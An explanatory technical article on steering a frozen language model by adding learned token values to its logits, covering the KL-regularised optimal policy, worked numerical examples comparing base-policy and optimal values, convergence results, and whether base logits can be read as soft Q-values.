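# Steering a fixed language model by adding learned token values to its logits

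## How a separate value function steers a fixed language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a sampling procedure draws one token, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. Value-guided decoding changes the probabilities just before the draw. A separately trained value function estimates how much reward each candidate token will lead to by the time the text is finished. The sampler multiplies these estimates by a constant and adds them to the model's scores for the tokens, called logits. The model's weights, the numbers set by its training, don't change, so the literature calls it a frozen, reference or base model.

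The reward is a number that measures how good a finished text is, and almost any scoring procedure can supply it. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the logarithm of a reply's length as one reward. Another was the log-probability, according to a classifier trained on human preferences, that the reply was helpful and harmless. For computer code, the reward can simply be whether the program passes its tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, class the approach as "guided decoding". Like prompting and direct changes to a model's internal activations, it is a way to control output after training has ended.

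### Writing as a sequence of decisions

The theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that lead to reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the standard way to apply these terms to text generation. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the text. Generation stops when the action is a special end-of-sequence token. That action receives the reward for the whole response, and every earlier action receives zero. In practice, a length cap guarantees that generation ends.

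Text generation is an unusually simple decision problem in its structure. Appending the same token to the same text always gives the same longer text, so the only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the model. No state ever repeats, because the text only grows, as Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. The problem is hard because a reply of three hundred tokens receives one reward, at the very end, and nothing before then indicates that one token is better than another.

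A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The base language model is a policy, π_ref, whose state s is the text so far and whose action a is the next token, so π_ref(a | s) is the probability that a comes after s.

These probabilities start out as raw scores. In the usual architecture, which *Thinking into the Future* (2026) sets out in brief, the last layer of the network maps an internal vector to one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

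π_ref(a | s) = exp(logit of a) / sum over all tokens b of exp(logit of b)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The logits in each context are therefore defined only up to an added constant, and the logarithms of the probabilities are themselves a valid set of logits.

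A value function links the reward, which comes only at the end of the text, to earlier token choices. The value of a partly written text under some policy, V(s), is the average final reward when that policy writes the rest. The Q-value of a token, Q(s, a), is the same average when the next token is a and the policy writes everything after it. Appending a token is deterministic and earns no reward before the text ends, so Q(s, a) equals the value of the text with a appended. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) relies on this equality. A single function that scores unfinished texts can therefore supply both quantities. Some papers call it a prefix scorer, others a critic. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse than average it is to write a at this point.

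A token's value depends on which policy writes the rest of the text. For the base-policy value, Q^ref, it is the unsteered base model. One could estimate Q^ref by appending the token, having the base model finish the text a thousand times, and averaging the scores. For the KL-optimal value, Q*, it is the best possible policy under a penalty for diverging from the base model. The two values can rank the same tokens differently. Computing either from scratch for every token in a vocabulary is impractical, so the methods train a network to predict one or the other.

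The penalty in that second definition needs a measure of straying, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a single choice of token it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over tokens a of π(a | s) × log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Over a whole text, the average divergences at the successive tokens add up.

### The steering rule

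Given a Q-value for each candidate token, the steered policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(λ Q(s, a))

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that the products must still be divided by their sum. The constant λ is the guidance strength. Its reciprocal η = 1/λ is a temperature: a high η weakens the values and a low η sharpens their effect. (The more familiar sampling temperature is a different setting, which divides the model's own logits.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Multiplying a probability by exp(λQ) is the same operation as adding λQ to the token's logit and then applying the softmax.

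The rule appears in several papers with different notation. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) and wrote the multiplier as β. Mudgal and colleagues derived it as the solution to an optimisation problem and wrote the multiplier as λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the rule for the whole family of token-level methods, with a general score in place of Q, and notes that the methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate that score.

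Suppose a model is answering a customer's complaint and has written "I am". Three tokens could come next. The reward is 1 if the customer finds the finished reply helpful and 0 if not. The base model gives "unable" a probability of 0.6, "sorry" 0.3 and "checking" 0.1. Their values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, which means that one in five replies that continue from "unable" turns out to be helpful, compared with four in five from "sorry".

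With λ = 2, the amounts to add to the logits are 0.4, 1.6 and 1.0. In terms of probabilities:

- "unable": 0.6 × exp(0.4) = 0.895
- "sorry": 0.3 × exp(1.6) = 1.486
- "checking": 0.1 × exp(1.0) = 0.272

The sum is 2.653, and dividing by it gives about 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10. "Sorry" has overtaken "unable", though "unable" still has a third of the probability because the base model favoured it so strongly. Other strengths give other compromises:

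| λ | "unable" | "sorry" | "checking" | Average value | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| without limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

At λ = 0, the values have no effect on the base model's output. As λ grows, probability concentrates on the token with the highest value until the choice is no longer random. The gains in average value shrink as this happens. Moving from 0 to 2 raises the average value by 0.16 and the divergence by 0.16, while moving from 5 to 10 raises the average value by only 0.06 and the divergence by another 0.41. Divergence also adds up across tokens, so a hundred choices with a divergence of 0.16 each would total about 16. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to totals below 10 because, they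 report, larger totals come with clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

The probability of "checking", unlike those of the other two tokens, rises very slightly and then falls as λ increases. A small increase in λ raises a token's probability whenever its value exceeds the current average. "Checking" has a value of 0.5, which is above the average of 0.41 at λ = 0 but below the average of 0.57 at λ = 2. The effect of increasing λ on a token therefore depends on how its value compares with those of the other tokens. Snell and colleagues' version of the rule makes this explicit by adding the advantage, Q − V, instead of Q. V is the same for every token in a given context, so subtracting it shifts all the logits equally and changes no probabilities.

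Even at unlimited strength, something of the base model can survive. If "unable" and "sorry" had tied at 0.8, they would end with two thirds and one third of the probability, in the base model's own ratio of two to one. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe the same effect for whole responses when the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the correct answers tie, and the limit is the base model's distribution restricted to them. (Dai and Du write λ for the temperature, the reciprocal of the λ above.)

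Strong guidance also magnifies errors in the learned values. A fourth token that makes no sense after "I am" might have a base probability of one in ten thousand and an erroneous value of 0.9. It would be some 2,500 times less probable than "sorry" at λ = 2, but about seven times more probable at λ = 100. Snell and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Their base model left a little probability on extremely unlikely tokens, whose learned values could be badly wrong.

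### What the arrangement offers

The usual alternative is to train the reward into the model itself, which Wang and colleagues note takes substantial computing resources for models with tens of billions of parameters. A value function can be a smaller network, and its owner can replace it without changing the model. Anyone who finds the steered text stilted can also lower λ and sample again, whereas training the reward into the model fixes the trade-off in its weights. According to Dai and Du, this control is also useful because learned rewards are imperfect, and a higher temperature (a lower λ) limits how far their errors can pull the text away from what the base model would have written.

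Separate value functions can also be combined by adding them, each multiplied by its own strength. In the complaint example, suppose a second function estimates how likely the reply is to be short, with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 and a strength of 1. Adding it to the first function's contribution changes the probabilities from 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10 to 0.51, 0.38 and 0.10, so "unable" leads again. For base-policy values, the weighted sum is exactly the value of the combined reward, because the average of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their averages. Someone still has to choose the strengths. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calculates the balance between reward and cost from a safety constraint instead of tuning it by hand.

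The method needs the base model's token probabilities, which are unavailable from a commercial service that returns only finished text. It also needs a value for each candidate token at each step, so many implementations save computation by scoring only the few tokens that the base model ranks highest. Blockwise selection also saves computation, by sampling several short continuations from the base model and keeping the one with the highest value. It doesn't change the individual token probabilities, so the rule above applies only to tokenwise guidance.

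### Two readings of the base logits

For each token, the steering rule adds the base logit and the output of a learned function. The second number is a value by construction, because someone chose a reward and trained the function to predict it. People who work on these methods describe the base logit in two ways.

On the prior reading, base logits are the log-probabilities of each continuation, given the text on which the model trained, and the learned values reweight those probabilities. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities one holds before new evidence arrives. Dai and Du present steering this way, with the base model supplying a starting distribution and the exponentiated reward reweighting it. The logits of "unable", "sorry" and "checking" are then the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and they don't measure which reply would be better.

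On the soft-Q reading, those same three numbers are already values. The term comes from a version of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for its randomness, or entropy, as well as for its results. The best policy in that setting samples actions from a softmax of their Q-values, which together form a soft Q-function. A language model also samples its tokens from a softmax of scores. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) concluded that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, but warned that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Blondel and colleagues reached a matching result from the chain rule of probability and suggested that it could help explain how a next-token predictor plans ahead. On this view, steering adds values for a chosen reward to values for a reward that nobody specified.

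Both readings give the same sampling rule. With λ = 2, the three steered logits are −0.11, 0.40 and −1.30 under either reading, and the model writes "sorry" just as often. The readings differ on what a trained predictor contains. Next-token training teaches a model to give high probability to whatever token came next in a body of text, with no explicit reward. If the resulting logits are values in a substantial sense, then a system that learned only to predict also ranks outcomes as better or worse, and a steering method works with or against that ranking. If they are only log-probabilities, everything evaluative in the steered system is in the added function, and setting λ to zero removes it. "Value" in both cases means expected reward. Whether a predictor could have values in the everyday sense, as a person does, is a further question, but arguing from the logits that it could would require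 the soft-Q reading to be true in a substantial sense.

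## Which values make the steered model optimal

The steering rule accepts any set of token values. To call one set optimal, one needs an objective, and the usual choice is the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = E_π[r] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for the finished text, and the divergence is measured over the whole text. The temperature η sets how much extra reward is needed to justify each unit of divergence. At η = 0.1, each unit must add at least 0.1 to the reward. The policy that maximises J follows the steering rule with the KL-optimal value Q*. Two well-known methods add the base-policy value Q^ref instead.

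### Solving the problem for one choice

Suppose that there is only one choice to make, that option a pays f(a), and that the base model picks a with probability π_ref(a). Define a candidate policy and its normalising constant:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(f(a)/η) / Z, where Z = sum over a of π_ref(a) exp(f(a)/η)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives f(a) = η log[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + η log Z. Substituting this for f in the objective leaves

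J(π) = η log Z − η KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π now appears only in the second term, which is zero at π = π* and negative everywhere else. So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is η log Z. Any other policy scores lower by η times its divergence from π*.

The same argument covers whole responses if each response counts as one option. The best distribution over complete texts y is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/η). One could sample from it without a value function by drawing complete texts from the base model and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(r/η). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation this requires grows with the largest ratio between the optimal and base probabilities of a response. That ratio can reach 2^T for a text of T tokens, even when no single token's probability needs to more than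 double. Token values avoid this extra computation by spreading the correction over the text.

### Working backwards from the last token

To find those values, start at the end. When token a finishes the text, its value is simply the reward. The one-choice solution then gives both the best policy for that last token and the best achievable score from that point, which is V*. One token earlier, the value of appending a is the best achievable score from the longer text. Repeating this back to the prompt gives three equations, where sa is the text s with a appended:

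Q*(s, a) = V*(sa)

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/η)

V*(s) = η log [sum over a of π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a)/η)]

*PITA* (2025) includes the proof by induction and treats the result as well established. Because divergences add up over tokens, V* already has the divergence penalty for all later steering subtracted from it.

The recursion looks expensive, since each value depends on every value after it. It collapses once one divides V* by η and exponentiates:

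exp(V*(s)/η) = sum over a of π_ref(a | s) exp(V*(sa)/η)

The right-hand side is a plain average over the base model's next token. Each term in it is also an average over the token after that, and so on until the text ends, where V* equals the reward. The nested averages combine into one average over complete continuations:

Q*(s, a) = η log E_ref[exp(r/η) | s, a]

Q* describes the best steered policy, but one can compute it from text generated by the unsteered model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their training method in *Q♯* on this formula, which they trace to work from 2018.

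The collapse depends on appending a token being deterministic. If an action's outcome were random, Q* would be the average of V* over the possible outcomes, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a minimal counterexample in which a policy has only one available action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. The expected reward is 0.5, but at η = 0.1 the closed form gives 0.93, because it is computed as if the policy could bias the coin. This problem doesn't arise in plain text generation, but it does when a model calls external tools with random outputs.

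In the complaint example at η = 0.5 (λ = 2), the KL-optimal values of "unable", "sorry" and "checking" are 0.41, 0.91 and 0.72, all higher than the base-policy values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Steering with the KL-optimal values gives these tokens probabilities of 0.38, 0.51 and 0.12, compared with 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10 under Q^ref. "Unable" keeps more of its probability because steering also applies to the later tokens and can make more than one in five of the replies that begin with it helpful.

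### What steering with the base-policy value optimises

Mudgal and colleagues derive their rule from a different objective, which they define separately for each context s. In the notation used here it is

J_λ(s; π) = λ [sum over a of π(a | s) Q^ref(s, a) − V^ref(s)] − KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))

The bracket is the expected gain from choosing one token with π and letting the base model write everything after it. The divergence is that of the single token. Theorem 2.1 in their paper states that the unique maximiser is proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp(λ Q^ref(s, a)), and the proof is the one-choice argument above with Q^ref as the payoff. (They write the base-policy value as V*, a symbol that most later papers keep for the KL-optimal value.)

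The theorem is correct for that objective, which assumes that the base model writes everything after the current token. But the sampler applies the rule at every token, so this assumption is false from the next token on. Mudgal and colleagues remark that their tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one. They also note that they evaluate with whole-text divergence, which favours the competing methods that optimise it directly.

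Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, make a stronger claim for the same rule. They present it in Proposition 3.1 as the solution to the sequence-level problem of maximising expected reward while keeping the divergence under a limit. That is false in general. Their derivation correctly starts by writing the new policy's gain over the base model as the sum of the advantages of the tokens it writes, averaged over the contexts it reaches. But they then optimise the token probabilities at one position as if these affected only the advantage at that position. A token also determines which contexts come next, and therefore the advantages available later. This omitted effect is small if the base model needs only a small change, as Han and colleagues assume.

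Zhang's analysis shows what the omission does to the probability of a complete text. Multiplying the token probabilities under Q^ref steering gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/η) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the base model's average of exp(advantage/η) at the t-th token. Without the denominator, this would be the optimal distribution. The two agree only if the product of the Z's is the same for every response to the prompt. Each Z_t is at least 1, and it is large when the candidate tokens differ greatly in value. Steering with Q^ref therefore penalises a text for passing through a point where the next choice matters a lot, though such a point is where a steered policy has the most to gain.

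### A counterexample with two branches

Zhou and colleagues built a small decision tree in which this penalty reverses the choice. Going left always pays 0.1. Going right leads to another choice, where the base model picks a path that pays 1 with probability 0.05 and a path that pays 0 otherwise. The base-policy values are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, so Q^ref favours left at every guidance strength. The KL-optimal value of left is also 0.1, because nothing remains to be steered there. For right it is

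Q*(right) = η log(0.05 exp(1/η) + 0.95)

At η = 0.1 this comes to 0.70, which is close to the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.1 × log 20 for making a 5% event nearly certain.

Zhou and colleagues leave the odds of the first choice open. If the base model goes left or right with equal probability, the results are as follows, with "reward" as the expected reward and "KL" as the divergence over both choices:

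| η | λ | Q^ref: goes left | Q^ref: reward | Q^ref: KL | Q*: goes left | Q*: reward | Q*: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.26 | 3.8 | 55% | 0.38 | 0.70 | 31% | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 62% | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.25% | 0.997 | 3.65 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.67 | almost never | 1.00 | 3.69 |

The unsteered model's expected reward is 0.075. Under Q^ref, expected reward rises to a peak of about 0.47 near λ = 6.7, then falls to 0.11 at λ = 100, even though every value is exactly correct. Stronger guidance makes the policy better at finding the winning path once it has gone right, but also makes it less likely to go right. By λ = 10 the policy already wins 99.9% of the time after going right, so further guidance only lowers the reward. Zhou and colleagues prove the limiting case in their Theorem 4.1. As η approaches zero, Q^ref steering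 always goes left, for a reward of 0.1, while the optimal policy always goes right, for a reward of 1.

At η = 0.1, the denominator in Zhang's formula accounts for the whole error. After the first choice, Z is 1 on the left branch and about 669 on the right. Steering with Q^ref therefore makes the ratio of the winning text's probability to the left-hand text's probability about 669 times smaller than it is at the optimum.

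Zhou and colleagues also compare divergences in their Theorem 4.2, which gives the limits as ln(1/p_L) for Q^ref and ln(1/p_R) for Q*, where p_L and p_R are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. They conclude that Q^ref steering diverges more when the base model rarely goes left. But these limits cover only the first choice. The optimal policy must also raise the probability of the winning path from 5% to near-certainty, which adds ln 20, or about 3.0. Over the whole text, Q^ref has the larger divergence only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R, or below about 4.8%. With equal odds, the whole-text limits are 0.69 for Q^ref and 3.69 for Q*, so in that case the optimal policy gets its higher reward by diverging more.

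A fair comparison therefore holds divergence fixed instead of η. Q^ref at η = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.44 with a divergence of 1.16, while Q* at η = 0.26 gets 0.52 with a slightly smaller divergence of 1.14. No policy can get more reward than a Q* policy without diverging further, because it would then have a higher J than the Q* policy, which maximizes J.

### When the two values nearly agree

The closed form makes the gap between the values explicit. One of Zhang's identities, applied to the continuations of a token, gives

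Q*(s, a) = Q^ref(s, a) + η KL(base continuations ‖ optimal continuations)

Q* is therefore never below Q^ref. The difference measures how much steering remains after the token. At the last token, no steering remains, so the two values are equal. This is why both methods behave identically once they are inside the right-hand branch.

For weak guidance, expanding the logarithm gives a more practical form:

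Q*(s, a) ≈ Q^ref(s, a) + Var_ref(r | s, a) / (2η)

The variance here is the variance of the final reward when the base model finishes the text. The correction shrinks as η grows, and it disappears if every continuation earns the same reward. Even a large correction has no effect if it is equal for all the candidate tokens, because the softmax cancels it. The two methods differ when the spread of rewards varies between tokens, such as when one token leads to a safe, mediocre result and another to a gamble. Q^ref is the gamble's average reward under the base model, while Q* allows for the steered policy playing it better. In the two-branch example, the variance is 0.0475 on the right and zero on the left. At η = 1, Q*(right) is 0.08 and Q^ref(right) is 0.05, a difference too small to change the ranking. Once λ passes about 1.4, Q* ranks right above left.

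At η = 0.1 the variance formula gives 0.29 for the right branch, less than half the true value of 0.70, so it can't replace Q* when guidance is strong. As guidance grows without limit, Q* approaches the best reward that any continuation can reach. According to Han and colleagues, Snell and colleagues' earlier method is designed to learn this limiting value, which means it leaves out the penalty for future divergence.

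The reward collapse in the two-branch example also depends on an intermediate reward. If every finished text instead earns exactly 0 or 1, and the sampler always takes the token with the highest Q^ref, the base-policy value can never fall as the text grows, because the best token's value is at least the average. If that value starts above zero, it must end at 1. With exact values, very strong guidance by Q^ref therefore always succeeds on such tasks, and Q* differs only in its divergence. In the complaint example, Q^ref would always write "sorry", with a divergence of at least 1.20. Q* would approach the base model's distribution over helpful replies, with first-token probabilities of 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12 and a total divergence of 0.89. This fits Zhou and colleagues' trials on mathematics problems, where the reward is 0 or 1. Q* improved accuracy over Q^ref by only about half a point to two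 points, but with less than half the divergence.

### What the Q♯ theorem guarantees

Everything so far assumes exact values, but Q* is the harder of the two to estimate when guidance is strong. Zhang notes that a lower temperature makes the exponential average more sensitive to rare high rewards. A sample of 20 continuations from the right-hand branch has a 36% chance of containing no successes. The estimate of Q* would then be 0, while the true value at η = 0.1 is 0.70.

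Zhou and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm can nonetheless approach the optimal policy. In each round, for each position in the text, the current steered policy writes up to that position, the algorithm picks the next token at random, and the base model finishes the text. The algorithm uses the resulting rewards to update its estimate of the whole distribution of rewards that the base model earns after each token. The closed form gives Q* from this distribution.

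The theorem needs transitions to be deterministic. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the family of functions available to the learner includes the true reward distribution. Finally, it assumes a learning procedure with low regret, one whose predictions over all rounds are nearly as good as those of the true distribution. Many earlier results in reinforcement learning theory required more, for example that the family remain closed under the backward recursion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall in J over K rounds is then at most a constant times

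A × V_max × [√(B × C) + B × E]

A is the number of possible tokens, and V_max is the largest reward. B is log(1/δ) plus the learner's regret. C sums the variability of exp(r/η), relative to its mean, when the base model finishes the text, over all rounds and positions. E is the largest value of exp((V_max − Q*)/η) at any token the base model might write. If B stays bounded, the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so the policies approach the optimum on average. It shrinks faster, roughly as (log K)/K, when the base model's rewards vary little.

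The guarantee covers eventual convergence, but its constants are too large to predict how a real system will perform. A is in the tens of thousands for a typical vocabulary. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, E can reach exp(10), or about 22,000. For rewards of exactly 0 or 1, Zhou and colleagues replace E with 1/p, which doesn't depend on η. Here p is the lowest success probability after any token the base model might write. But the success probability after the last token of a wrong answer is zero, so 1/p is infinite and only the exponential bound applies. A neural network trained in the usual way is also not guaranteed to meet the assumptions of realizability and low regret.

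Zhou and colleagues' proof bounds the shortfall by the sum of the value errors at all positions, so it allows small errors to accumulate over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that they can. In one of their examples, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the target is the same distribution restricted to texts without a c. The estimate of exp(Q*/η) is 10% too high when the latest letter is a and exact otherwise. The sampler then writes the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, the expected count of a's is 1.5 standard deviations too high. Over 10,000 letters, it is nearly five standard deviations too high, so the output distribution barely overlaps with the target.

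In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the estimate is the true value delayed by one token. It is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives every candidate token the same score, so the sampler reproduces the base model exactly. They also identify a kind of error that doesn't build up from token to token. If the learned values are the exact values for a slightly different reward, their errors at successive tokens are consistent with one another, and the final distribution is only as wrong as the values themselves.

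## What the mathematics says about reading base logits as values

The backward recursion for Q* computes token values from a reward. It can also be inverted to compute, from any set of logits, a reward for which those logits are the optimal values. Blondel and colleagues give both mappings in a paper of December 2025, revised in May 2026. How much we can learn about a particular model by reading its logits as soft Q-values therefore depends on what the recovered reward contains.

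### From logits to a reward and back

Blondel and colleagues start with no reference model. A policy earns a reward r(s, a) for each token plus a bonus equal to the entropy of its choices, with the temperature set to 1. Write q(s, a) for the logit of token a in context s, and let

V(s) = log [sum over a of exp(q(s, a))]

This is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. In entropy-rewarded reinforcement learning it is also the soft value of the context, a smoothed maximum over the scores of the available tokens. The reward that goes with the logits is

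r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(sa)

except that the end-of-sequence token earns its own logit. Moving V to the other side gives q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa), known as the soft Bellman equation. A token's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the context it leads to. Scores that satisfy this equation in every context define the optimal policy for r. The logits satisfy it automatically, because the formula for r is the same equation rearranged.

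The correspondence between rewards and logits is one-to-one, but computing logits from rewards takes far more computation than the reverse. Finding the rewards along a text requires only the logits at each position, so the work grows with vocabulary size times length. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is half a million numbers. Finding the logits from the rewards requires summing over every possible continuation, so the work grows as vocabulary size to the power of length, which is about 10^47 in the same example.

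Anyone who starts with a reward therefore has to train a network to approximate the logits. Blondel and colleagues show that if no logit is wrong by more than ε, the divergence between the resulting distribution and the optimal one is at most 2Tε for a text of T tokens. With 300 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 6, so errors that are negligible at one token may still matter over a whole reply. A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can make ε as small as desired, but the theorem Blondel and colleagues use to show this requires internal vectors whose size grows with the vocabulary.

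They also compare two networks that learn from example texts. One predicts the next token, and the other gives each complete text a single score, which a softmax over all possible texts turns into a probability. If the networks can represent any function, both reach the same minimum loss. Blondel and colleagues checked this on synthetic languages small enough for a computer to sum over every text. The two networks' loss curves were nearly identical throughout training and converged to the same value, and the formula above converted the second network's scores into the first network's logits. The agreement held across several model sizes and ratios of text length to vocabulary size.

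The check confirms the algebra on models that training can bring close to their optimum. The proof treats the logits as a table with a free entry for every context, and it ignores the limits of real networks and training that stops short of the minimum. Next-token prediction is also harder than scoring complete texts, because the predictor must compute the immediate score and the value of all possible futures from the earlier tokens alone, while a scorer can read the whole text. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much harder this is to learn.

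### What the recovered reward contains

The V subtracted at one token is the log-denominator of the softmax at the next, so most terms cancel when one adds up the rewards along a text:

r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) = log π_ref(text | prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect comparisons between replies to one prompt. The rest is the log-probability of the text. The base model is therefore the optimal policy for a reward that scores each text by its log-probability under that same model.

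Any language model is optimal in this sense. With log π_ref as the reward, the entropy-rewarded objective is E_π[log π_ref] + H(π), where H is the entropy. This equals −KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is largest when π is the base model. Even a network with random weights, which outputs gibberish, is optimal when its own log-probabilities are the reward. The recovered reward also does not have to resemble anything that people want. In the complaint example, the base logits rank "unable" first and "checking" last, while the chance of a helpful reply is highest for "sorry" and lowest for "unable".

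Without the entropy bonus, the best policy for this reward would always write the single most probable text. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note that such texts are often poor. In machine translation, for example, methods that take the whole distribution into account can produce substantially better texts. The text with the highest recovered reward is therefore often not the best one.

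The logits also leave open how the reward divides among the tokens. Adding a number c(s) to every logit in context s changes no probability, but it raises V(s) by c(s), and the reward becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − c(sa)

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change reward shaping. Along a text the added terms cancel, apart from c(prompt). Suppose that a base model writes A or B as its first token with equal probability, and that after A it ends the text with a token X 1% of the time. The log-probabilities are one valid set of logits. Adding a constant to all the logits in the context after A gives others:

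| Added to every logit after A | Reward for writing A | Reward for then writing X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −4.61 | −5.30 |
| 3 | −3.69 | −1.61 | −5.30 |
| −0.69 | 0 | −5.30 | −5.30 |

All three sets of logits give each text the same probability. In the top row, the reward for each token is its log-probability, received as the model writes it, while in the bottom row the whole reward comes at the last token. A real network outputs particular logits, so it has a particular V(s), but the next-token loss depends only on probabilities and is the same for every row. These shifts don't change q(s, a) − V(s), which is the token's log-probability. Any model's logits can therefore be read as soft Q-values, and for complete texts this reading adds no information beyond their likelihoods.

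The equation does bear on planning. The probability of writing A first must equal the total probability of all texts that begin with A, so an accurate first logit depends on everything that could follow. Blondel and colleagues use this to answer a 2024 argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. They attribute the difficulty to minimizing the training loss rather than to the loss itself. In a plain-language summary for the 2026 ICML conference, they write that a perfect predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". But a network could learn the right probability for A from how often texts in its training data begin with A, without representing any continuation. The result shows that looking ahead is compatible with next-token training, but it does not show how a given network computes its logits.

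### Papers that state an identity

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, claim only that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". Their proof follows Rafailov and colleagues. They note that the model and the optimal policy are both softmaxes, set Q* equal to the logits, and choose the reward that makes the soft Bellman equation hold. The proof is sound, but it does not depend on the model having been trained, so it applies equally to random logits.

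Zhang and colleagues' training method needs more information than the logits contain. It adjusts a model until η log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] matches r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s) for each reasoning step a. They take V from a tree search or a separate value network. V couldn't come from the policy's probabilities, which are the same for every choice of c(s). The starting model appears in the formula as the distribution to reweight, which fits the reading of base logits as a prior. Three rounds of this training raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 74.6% to 80.6%. The gain is evidence for training on outside value estimates, but it doesn't show that the original logits contained them.

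In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim, that ordinary pre-training makes the logits identical to the soft Q-function that best explains the training text. They compare next-token training, which maximises the average log-probability of the tokens in the corpus, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations by maximising the average of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the same tokens. Since V is the log of the softmax denominator, the two expressions are equal up to a constant factor and have the same solutions.

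That equality doesn't establish the identity. The solutions come in families that differ by c(s), and neither objective ties the Q-value of one token to the values at the next. The soft Bellman equation is used only afterwards, to define the reward. In describing their method, Chen and colleagues assume that pre-training makes the base model consistent with that equation.

They acknowledge that shaping leaves the reward ambiguous, but argue that softmax normalisation makes it unique. The three rows of the table above are a counterexample, because they have different token rewards but identical normalised probabilities. A convention could make the reward unique. For instance, setting V(s) to zero everywhere makes each token's reward its log-probability. Choosing the smallest reward by some measure would also work, but maximising likelihood doesn't impose that choice.

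*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reformulates inverse soft Q-learning as likelihood training plus a temporal-difference penalty. The penalty depends on the difference between a token's value and the value of the context it leads to. That difference changes with c(s), so the penalty can favour some shifted logits over others. Standard next-token training doesn't include this penalty.

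Chen and colleagues also conclude that the recovered reward converges to the one that generated the corpus. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people's writing is the output of an entropy-rewarded optimal policy, and they only hypothesise that a Transformer can represent the required Q-function. Their practical method needs weaker assumptions. They describe the recovered reward as a measure of statistical likelihood that does not reflect whether a deduction is sound, and they correct it using sampled solutions that pass a check on the final answer. In their combined formula, the V terms cancel, leaving the correction and the temperature times the base model's log-probability for each token.

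### Why separately computed values do not add up

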